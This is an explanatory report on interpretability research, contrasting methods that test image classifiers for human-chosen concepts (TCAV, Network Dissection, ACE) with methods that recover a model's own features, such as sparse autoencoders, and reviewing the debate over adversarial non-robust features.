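# Should interpretability look for human concepts in AI models or recover the models' own?

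## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what goes on inside a trained model. Most of these models are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "zebra", by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rules that the layers follow, by adjusting millions of numbers (billions in larger models) until the outputs are right. The resulting program works, but its makers cannot read it. Researchers disagree about what it would mean to read it. Some start from a concept that people already have and test whether the network represents and uses it. Others first separate the network's internal numbers into parts, without a list of concepts to look for, and then ask what the parts mean.

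### One network, studied twice

Researchers have tried both approaches on Google's image classifier GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked whether stripes matter when the network recognises a zebra. They ran photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network, then trained a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the network's internal numbers. They used that classifier to test whether slightly increasing "stripedness" inside the network raised the score for "zebra". It did, and wherever the results passed a significance test, "striped" mattered more than the other textures they tried, such as "dotted". Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), became the best-known test of its kind.

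Seven years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) took the other approach to the early layers of the same network. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of internal numbers as a sum of a few recurring parts, and then inspected the parts. Earlier researchers had catalogued a family of neurons in those layers that respond to curves, but the family had gaps. Some of the autoencoder's parts were curve detectors that filled the gaps, which neuron-by-neuron inspection had missed. Gorton was interested in curves from the start, and that interest guided how the results were read, but nobody had given the autoencoder pictures labelled "curve".

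The stripes test could have found a missing curve detector only if someone had thought to test for curves. Gorton's parts don't directly resolve the question about zebras.

### Activations, directions, concepts and features

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. One version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, cuts an image into patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 768 axes, and a *direction* is a vector in that space. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. Suppose a layer had only three numbers and the direction for "striped" were (0.6, 0, 0.8). A photograph with the activation (3, 1, 2) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, and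 one with the activation (1, 4, 0) would score 0.6. Researchers would say that the network represents stripes more strongly in the first photograph.

That last step is an interpretation that the arithmetic does not guarantee. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a direction.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a concept named in advance. The stripes classifier is a probe that draws a flat boundary between the activations of striped and random photographs, and the direction for "striped" is the vector at right angles to that boundary. A *concept* is a category or property used to sort cases, and people, a model or both may have it. The philosopher Tim Räz's *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) separates a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it,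 from its meaning, which includes its links to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). A set of example photographs gives a probe only part of an extension, so fifty pictures of striped objects do not settle whether the concept is stripes, patterned fabric or parallel high-contrast edges.

A *feature*, as the word is used by people who extract them, is a unit that some method proposes as one of the parts from which a model's activations are built. The usual proposal is that each part is a direction. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, write the idea down as the linear representation hypothesis: an activation *a* equals a weighted sum of directions,

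*a* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where there are far more directions than numbers in the activation, the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and almost all the weights *z* are zero for any given input. On DINOv2 they fitted 32,000 directions to those 768 numbers, allowed about eight to be active per patch, and recovered more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Single neurons would be simpler units, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

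Researchers disagree about whether a part has to be a direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) re-examines InceptionV1 with a method whose units are small groups of directions, and reports that the curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous curved surface in activation space. Gorton's several detectors and this single surface may well be two descriptions of the same thing. But the methods still produce different lists of parts for one of the most closely studied networks, because each allows a different shape of part. A researcher who doesn't choose concepts in advance still has to choose what shape a part can take.

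Probes are *supervised* methods because they are trained on examples that a person has already labelled. Sparse autoencoders are *unsupervised* because they are trained on activations without any labelled concepts. A person then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and writes a *label* for it, such as "curve, opening to the left".

### Why the early work started from people

Interpretability had a fast-growing literature in 2016 but no agreed meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers invoked trust, fairness, causality and the "right to explanation" in new European Union rules, often without defining interpretability. In Lipton's reading, these motives all reflected a gap between a model's test score and what people wanted from the model. One of Lipton's examples is a model for predicting death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma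 as lower-risk. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who got urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who saw asthma in the model's explanation would question the rating, because asthma is a familiar medical concept.

The people who needed explanations were largely those who used models to make decisions at work. The organisers' statement for the 2017 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding on prison sentences and executives entering markets, all with help from models whose workings do little to reassure them. Its list of topics includes the psychology of human concept learning.

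In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They argued that it is needed when goals such as safety or fairness cannot be fully specified, because no score can then certify that a system meets them and people have to inspect its reasoning instead. Because the definition depends on human understanding, the evaluation they rated most direct tests an explanation with the people it is meant to help. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers would give it to doctors and see whether they diagnose better.

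Interpretability research tended to emphasise human concepts, but some researchers focused on the models' own. A 2016 NeurIPS workshop, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, was about the features that models learn for themselves. Its organisers described these features as typically "a priori unknown" and hoped to learn something about the world from them.

The 2017 definition is compatible with either emphasis, since terms can be understandable because the listener already has them or because the listener could learn them. In much of the early work, researchers assumed without arguing for it that the listener should already have the terms, and one of the definition's two authors later came to think this was a mistake.

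### Machine concepts and human concepts

Been Kim, the lead author of the stripes test, wrote about a version of the problem from the beginning. The TCAV paper describes one space for the model's internal states and another for the concepts people think in, and treats an interpretation as a function from the first to the second. Kim and colleagues concede there that this function may leave some aspects of the model's space unexplained. In 2022, Kim presented the problem as two overlapping regions, with some things that only people can represent and some that only machines can, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022).

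In the December talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) called the set of machine concepts *M* and the set of human concepts *H*. She was most interested in *M minus H*, the concepts that machines have and people lack. Her example was move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can make some sense of the move in hindsight, she said, but they cannot generalise from it. She also gave a human comparison, the Korean word *jeong*, which means an attachment between liking and love that only grows over time. An outsider can learn what the word means, but has to learn a fair amount about Korea in the process.

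Kim then changed her view. She told the audience that for years "we pretended M is H because we didn't have anything better", and she included her own work among the methods that had gone wrong this way.

Her evidence was narrower than her confession, because it concerned only saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image for its importance to a prediction. In 2018 she and her colleagues had scrambled a trained network's weights, which made its predictions random, yet people could not tell the resulting maps from the originals. Later work proved that for a large class of such methods, a score of zero does not show that the model ignores a pixel. These results undermine saliency maps, but neither tests a concept such as stripes, and the TCAV paper had itself criticised saliency maps. So the talk shows that the best-known advocate of human concepts had changed her mind about the field's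 direction, but it does not by itself show that concept tests fail.

In answer to a question, she said that M is too big to learn in full and that parts of it may be beyond human intelligence, so the field has to choose which machine concepts are worth the effort. She offered her work on teaching chess grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero as a sign that people can learn some of them.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap of M and H would prove on careful inspection to differ between people and machines. They explicitly assume that human and machine concepts differ, so this still needs testing case by case.

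### What each aim has going for it

The medical example in the TCAV paper is a good argument for looking for human concepts. The model graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). Kim and colleagues tested it for signs that doctors look for and found that a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 was raising the score for level 1. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. She could respond at once because the finding was in terms she already used, and she could also have told them if their images of aneurysms were poor examples.

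Similar demands arise in law. Lipton points out that the European rules suggest people should be able to contest a decision, which requires an explanation whose claims could be shown to be false. It is hard to see how a borrower could dispute "feature 20,417 was high" the way they could dispute a count of late payments. An auditor checking whether a hiring model uses race also needs an answer about race, whatever the model's internal parts are.

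The argument for recovering the model's own concepts starts from the fact that predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation requires knowing the units that drive its behaviour, and those may be units nobody would have thought to test. Fel and colleagues ranked the features of DINOv2, a vision model, by how strongly each is active on average and how much weight an image classifier built on DINOv2 gives it. Some of the important features, which they named "Elsewhere" features, are active everywhere in the image except on the object. A researcher listing concepts for recognising rabbits would include ears and fur, and perhaps grass, but probably not "all of the picture that is not rabbit".

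The point matters especially for safety. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, and a list of concepts to test for would be incomplete too. Kim argues that a machine's unexpected behaviour is likely to come from M minus H. If she is right, an audit confined to human concepts is weakest at detecting unexpected behaviour. Her claim is a conjecture, though, and auditors also worry about familiar concepts, because a model can do plenty of harm with one as ordinary as race.

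### Omission, mismatch and false label

Both approaches can fail in distinct ways. This report sorts the cases that follow under the three names below, which are not standard terms in the field.

An *omission* occurs when the model uses something for which the explanation has no concept. Network Dissection, an early method for naming neurons, compares the image regions that excite a neuron with regions that a segmentation program has outlined and named from a fixed list. Räz notes that the method cannot detect a concept missing from the list. Worse, it can still return the best match from the list. He likens this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best hypothesis in a set may be false because the true one was never in the set. An "Elsewhere" feature might well be labeled "grass".

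In a *mismatch*, the human concept and the model's overlap but don't cover exactly the same cases. Räz gives the example of a network that classifies scenes such as airfields and hangars and seems to have learned the concept "airplane". He suggests that the network may instead be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The two concepts coincide on ordinary photographs of airfields, so a test that uses only such photographs won't reveal the mismatch, however many it includes. Revealing it requires images that fit only one of the concepts, such as a polished pipeline or a canvas-covered biplane.

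A *false label* arises when a researcher finds a feature first and then gives it a human name that fits only some of what it does. Räz mentions a neuron that responds to a mix of cats and cars. A researcher who saw only the cat examples would label it "cat", and anyone who relied on that label would misread the network when the neuron responded to a car. Researchers took up sparse autoencoders partly to split such neurons into cleaner parts. But someone still labels each part after looking at a sample of examples, and the sample may not include everything the part responds to.

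## Testing image classifiers for concepts people chose

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was an early large-scale search for human concepts inside image classifiers. It examined neurons one at a time to count how many match something that has an English name. These neurons, which the paper calls units, are filters that the network slides across an image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responds at each position.

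### Matching neurons to a list

To score a match, Bau and colleagues needed pictures in which people had already marked where each concept appeared. They merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

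They ran every Broden image through the network and found, for each unit, the level that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image, kept the regions above that level, and compared them with the regions people had marked for each concept. The measure is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them),

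where both counts run over the whole dataset. Suppose a unit's strongest regions cover 100,000 pixels, dogs cover 300,000, and 40,000 pixels belong to both. The IoU for "dog" is 40,000 / 360,000, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and they give it the label with the highest score. That is a low bar. If the two regions are the same size, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough to clear it. They report that moving the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks the same.

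They also trained AlexNet, a small classifier, to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts, and asked crowdworkers to check the labels on its units. The crowdworkers accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. According to the longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), 114 of these were object units and 12 were colour units. In the first layer, people could describe 57 of 96 units, and nearly all of those responded to colours or textures.

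Among the units that people could describe, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels people had written. Raters saw only the fifteen images that activated a unit most, so even the 91% acceptance rate is little evidence of how units respond to other images. A person described one unit as detecting "horizontal lines", but the program labelled it "crosswalk". A unit in GoogLeNet responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets, so "airplane" would be a false label for it. This is close to Räz's worry about the airplane that is really a shiny tube.

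### Rotating the network's axes

With 1,197 concepts and a low threshold for a match, some units were bound to match something. Szegedy and colleagues had also reported in 2014 that random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as the units themselves, which made the matches look even less special. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the representation. In a layer with two units, one for dogs and one for lamps, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units that each respond to a blend of dogs and lamps. The layer loses no information, because turning the axes back recovers the original numbers exactly.

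They applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted again. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So the network's axes line up with human categories far better than arbitrary axes do, and the length of the concept list cannot explain most of the matches. It might explain some of those that remained after the rotation.

The rotation need not change any predictions, since the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the top layers on both the original and the rotated activations, and accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. A network can therefore be about as accurate as another but much harder to describe in human terms. Ordinary engineering choices can have a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during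 training, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5% but the number of detectors dropped significantly.

### Concepts spread over several neurons

A layer of 256 filters cannot have a separate filter for each of a thousand concepts, so Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for concepts in combinations of filters. For each Broden concept, they learned one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the filters' thresholded activation maps would outline the concept in an image. They learned a second set of weights for the simpler task of deciding whether the concept appears in the image.

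In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter at outlining about 76% of concepts, and at the yes-or-no task for about 88%. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or covered tiny areas of the image. Outlining worked best with 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Filters also contributed to several concepts at once. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a category that people might recognise but that Broden does not list as a single concept.

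This fits with the rotation test. A random mixture of units matches human concepts worse than single units do, but a mixture fitted to a particular concept usually matches that concept better than a single unit does.

Fong and Vedaldi also examined images beyond those that activate a filter most. For "dog" and "train", the best single filter often scored zero on images that contained the concept, frequently because its response never reached the threshold. The galleries of top images in many papers on neurons omit these cases.

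A harder problem is that the vector of weights for a concept can depend on the task researchers choose for fitting it. The researchers compared the vectors for different concepts in the same network. When they fitted the weights to outline dogs, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", but when they fitted them to decide whether an image contained a dog, the nearest were "muzzle" and "paw".

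### From finding a concept to measuring its effect

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the network uses it. A network might detect grass in every photograph of a dog without using it to classify the breed. TCAV, the method Kim and colleagues used for the stripes test, also measures the concept's effect on the output.

1. They pick a concept, a class and a layer, and collect images that show the concept along with random images.
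2. They record the layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them.
3. They take the vector *v* of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side. This is the *concept activation vector*.
4. For each image *x* of the class, they compute how fast the class score *h* changes as the activation *f*(*x*) moves along *v*. This is the directional derivative, *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation.
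5. They count the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is above zero. This share is the TCAV score.
6. They repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a *t*-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

In a layer with only two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, three striped photographs might have the activations (4, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 2), and three random photographs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The line 4*a*₁ + 3*a*₂ = 18 separates the two groups, because 4*a*₁ + 3*a*₂ is 25, 27 and 26 for the striped photographs and 10, 11 and 9 for the random ones. A unit vector at right angles to this line is (0.8, 0.6).

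Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as *a*₁*a*₂ − *a*₂². The gradient is then (*a*₂, *a*₁ − 2*a*₂). For a zebra photograph whose activation is (4, 3), the gradient is (3, −2), so *S* = 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. As a check, moving the activation by 0.01 along the vector raises the score from 3 to about 3.012.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | *S* along (0.8, 0.6) | *S* along (0.6, 0.8) |
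|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| (4, 3) | (3, −2) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| (1, 3) | (3, −5) | −0.6 | −2.2 |

Three of the four values along (0.8, 0.6) are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on each value's sign, so the 0.4 counts as much as the 2.2.

The last column uses the vector for another line, 3*a*₁ + 4*a*₂ = 17. That line also separates the six training photographs perfectly, but its TCAV score is 0.5, which means no effect. The six photographs do not determine which direction represents "striped", so the conclusion about zebras depends on which direction the classifier finds. The repeated runs in step 6 are meant to catch concepts whose scores are this unstable.

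### The three main experiments

The zebra result holds up reasonably well by this standard. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but the significance test removed it. In many of the experiments, the classifier separated a concept from related concepts, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random images. A high score for stripes then means that they matter more than the other textures in the comparison. Kim and colleagues also found that a "female" concept mattered for the class "apron" and that ping-pong balls were linked to a particular race, although neither gender nor race was among the network's labels.

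For a stricter check, they built a dataset in which they could estimate the right answer. It contained pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed at the bottom. They trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the words were wrong. A network could classify by the picture, the word or both, so they removed the words and measured how far accuracy fell. The cab class depended mostly on the picture in all four networks, while the cucumber class depended on the picture in some and on the word in others. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

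They also showed saliency maps for two of these networks to 50 people, who correctly picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. This is good evidence against the maps. The evidence for TCAV is more limited, because a printed word and a photographed cab are very different concepts. The experiment does not show that TCAV can separate concepts that usually occur together.

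The retinopathy experiment had no known right answer. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with it and low for an irrelevant one. The finding that the wrong type of aneurysm was raising the score for mild cases depends on the aneurysm vector representing only aneurysms. Those aneurysms are more common in moderate cases, so a classifier trained on pictures of them could partly be detecting other features that moderate cases share. Kim and colleagues did not report trying the correction that the doctor wanted.

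### Doing without the list

TCAV has no fixed vocabulary, but a person still has to think of each concept, such as "striped", and find pictures of it. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) tried to automate this work with a method called ACE. It cuts the images of one class into segments at several scales, resizes each segment to a full image and runs it through a network. A clustering program then groups segments with similar activations and discards those that fit no group. In police van images, patches of asphalt should form a cluster because nearly every van stands on a road, while a patch of grass that appears in only one image should be discarded. The TCAV score then measures how much each cluster matters to the class. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), the centre of each cluster replaces the concept vector,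 so the method needs no labelled examples.

ACE still depends on settings that people choose. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, by default takes 50 images per class, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the results into 10 concepts, though users can change these numbers. ACE's creators acknowledge that its output depends on the segmentation, the clustering and, above all, whether segments the network represents as similar also look similar to people. Each concept must also be a patch of the image. Asphalt can be cut out as a segment, but this would be hard to do for DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, which respond to everything except the object.

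Even a good set of concepts may omit the one that matters most. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure this. The idea is to throw away the activations, keep only the scores for how strongly each part of an image matches each concept, and see how well the rest of the network can still classify. A second model learns to turn those scores back into activations, which then pass through the remaining layers. The *completeness score* is

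η = (accuracy using only the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of guessing).

If a ten-class model is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate, and predictions from the concept scores alone are 70% accurate, then η = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give an example in which a list omits just one concept and has a completeness of 0, so the number of concepts in a list is not a reliable measure of its completeness. A model receives a row of coin flips and outputs whether the number of heads is odd. A list with one concept per coin has a completeness of 1, but leaving out any coin lowers it to 0, because the missing coin makes either answer equally likely. The 2019 paper uses a method from game theory to divide credit among concepts. It averages how much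 each concept adds to completeness across all the groups of other concepts it could be added to. In the coin example, every coin gets an equal share.

Completeness directly tests whether a list of concepts leaves something out, which Network Dissection and TCAV don't do. A low score means that the model relies on something outside the list, but doesn't identify it. A set of directions can score high and still have meaningless or misleading names because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, even a random direction in activation space carries some information about the answer. The formula also compares accuracies, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. A complete set of concepts therefore may not account for the model's errors, which are often what people want explained.

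### Does a separating classifier show that the model has the concept?

For all these vectors, the evidence that the model has a concept such as "striped" is that a classifier can separate striped from random photographs using the model's activations. Success on the photographs used for training is almost no evidence, because a layer often contains more numbers than the researcher has photographs, and a flat boundary can then usually separate any two sets, however arbitrary. Accuracy on photographs not used for training is better evidence. It shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of picture, though that information may not be about stripes.

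Yeh and colleagues describe a case in which the inference goes wrong. A model classifies animals purely by colour, and in the data 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A classifier trained on pictures of cats will produce a direction close to "white". Moving along it changes the output, so TCAV is likely to identify "cat" as important to the model, even though the model uses only colour. The derivative in step 4 does not prevent this error, because it measures the vector's effect and not whether the vector represents "cat".

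In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested for this and two related faults. They generated simple images of coloured, textured shapes so they would know which properties defined each class.

**Entanglement.** Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on data in which colour and shape were independent and another on data in which triangles were the only red shapes. Both networks had to recognise "striped triangles". In the first, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too, because its vector had become similar to the vector for "triangle". The second network still correctly classified every image in its test set that contained a striped triangle, and they conclude that it was probably not using redness. Even in ordinary data, the "red" vector pointed away from "blue" and "green", so it also meant "not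 blue" and "not green".

**Inconsistency across layers.** If the vectors for "striped" in two layers mean the same thing, adding the first in the earlier layer should have the same effect as adding the second in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that for this to hold on every input, the computation between the layers must be linear except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the vector. They think a real network is unlikely to have that form. A concept's measured effect on a class can also differ between layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the vectors for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer they tested. Yet stripes appeared to favour "tiger" and "leopard" in layers near the end of the network and to make no difference in earlier ones. For 14% of the concept and class pairs in ResNet-50, and 23% in the artificial data, the direction of the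 effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the rest.

**Dependence on position.** If the example photographs show stripes mostly on the right, the vector may represent "stripes on the right". For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", a vector trained on stripes on the left had a high score, while one trained on stripes on the right often had no significant effect. A researcher with only right-hand examples could have wrongly concluded that stripes were irrelevant to the class.

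These results don't mean that concept vectors are arbitrary, since TCAV picked out the right two concepts in the independent data and tracked the right answer in the caption experiment. But a classifier that separates the examples from the counterexamples shows only that the model's activations distinguish those two sets. To show that the activations distinguish the concept itself, a researcher needs cases in which the concept or a rival appears without the other, such as red squares and blue triangles.

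### A skin cancer model that looked right

Nicolson and colleagues recommend remedies that are easy to apply: training vectors in several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether the similarities make sense, and mapping which positions in the image contribute most to each vector. They tried these checks on a model that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. The concepts were clinical signs that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks, and three irrelevant features, including a ruler in the picture.

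Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither of their two sets of vectors for clinical signs could give meaningful scores. In the first results, irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. But with random photographs as counterexamples, the classifiers for the signs were only 50–65% accurate, and 50% is chance. Using photographs in which experts had marked the sign as absent raised accuracy to 60–75%, but it also gave opposite signs similar vectors. The vector most similar to "regular vascular structures" was the one for "irregular vascular structures", perhaps because both classifiers had used the same counterexamples.

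The ruler was a clearer concept, and the classifiers for it were far more accurate. Even so, a ruler appeared to make a malignant rating more likely at one layer and less likely at another, so the researchers drew no conclusion.

I find the clinical result the more worrying of the two for anyone who plans to rely on such tests, because the scores agreed with medical knowledge. A doctor who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

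### The methods in 2025 and 2026

These methods now have a modest role as established tools and baselines. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares a newer method against Network Dissection and Net2Vec. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) applies ACE to networks that diagnose crop diseases. TCAV's descendants have appealed most to fields with a settled vocabulary, and Yeh and colleagues list uses in tumour detection, heart scans and classifying tropical cyclones. Many of these studies may need re-examining. Nicolson and colleagues name nine papers that could have benefited from checking for entanglement, including a study of chess concepts in AlphaZero.

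Researchers have also applied probes to language models, where they are an alternative to sparse autoencoders. Others have built the list of concepts into the model, creating what are called concept bottleneck models. How much a list leaves out is still an open question, which *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* returned to in September 2026.

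## What human concepts leave out of image classifiers

A classifier may rely on patterns that people can't see in the pictures and so couldn't illustrate for a TCAV test. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. In a well-known case, a change too faint for people to notice makes a network label a panda as a gibbon.

Researchers had mostly treated these errors as defects, caused for instance by a network learning chance patterns in its training set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations can instead change patterns that do indicate the class, which networks use and people miss.

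### Robust and non-robust features

In that paper, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks, so the word covers more than the parts of an activation. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they label two classes *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is *useful* if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means that it tends to point to the correct class. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change δ to each image:

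E[ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose one feature averages 0.8 and the permitted changes to an image can lower that by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because its average stays at 0.7 or above. Another feature averages 0.3, but an attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. This feature is useful but *non-robust* because it helps on ordinary photographs but points to the wrong class under attack. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, whichever kind of feature produces it.

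The definition limits the size of a change and does not mention people, but it matters for human concepts because the changes it permits are too small for people to notice.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including birds, cats and deer. They first trained a network in the ordinary way. For each training photograph, they then picked a new class, altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the altered pictures look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

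When the new classes were chosen at random, the fresh network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs and the 10% expected from guessing.

In a stricter version, a fixed rule determined the new class from the old one. If the rule turns birds into cats and cats into deer, every training picture labelled "cat" shows a bird. A network that learned what people see would then call a real cat a deer, and would do worse than guessing. The fresh network instead scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, networks scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

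Only the faint alterations connected the label "cat" to real cats. What the new network learned from them helped it classify unaltered photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats, not just quirks of the original network.

An explanation limited to stripes, fur and ears would omit these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, explanations of it cannot be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They think fixing this requires training the network with human assumptions about which features to use.

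### The replies

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to examine the claim. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling result with his own code. The disagreement was about what the result means.

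Goh suspected that the alterations had added some visible information about the new labels. When labels are assigned at random, visible features start out unrelated to them, so even a faint alteration can create a slight link. He found that this contributed a little to the result in the random version, but he found no evidence of it in the fixed-rule version, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

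In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't carry over to other networks. Training a new network on them does not teach it to classify real photographs, so they are flaws of one particular network. The original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explaining that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, only to show that fixing every bug would not eliminate adversarial examples.

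*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) objected that the experiment was one case of a more general effect. A network trained only on another network's mistakes, with the wrong labels left in place, can also learn to classify ordinary photographs. The original team replied that both experiments pass useful features from one network to another. For example, a mediocre network might label green pictures "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A network trained on those mistakes would learn that green suggests "frog", which is often right. The reply seems correct, but people can see green backgrounds, so learning from wrong labels doesn't show that a feature is hidden from them. In the relabelling experiment, the claim that the features are hidden depends on how small the alterations are.

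Even then, "hidden" may be too strong. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner cites a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at several kinds of adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. Their accuracy was well above chance.

### Patterns, noise or artefacts

Buckner accepts that non-robust features can be predictive but argues that they may still be *artefacts*, systematic patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself changed. Weather forecasters who understand the effect can use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

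His closest comparison comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. If a non-robust feature is like this, a network could use it to classify well even though it corresponds to nothing in the animal.

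Buckner takes just as seriously the possibility that classifiers detect real features that people cannot see. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. He suggests running many different methods on the same data, since a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of one method. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when they trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. But all five were image classifiers trained on the same sort of data, so they could share an artefact.

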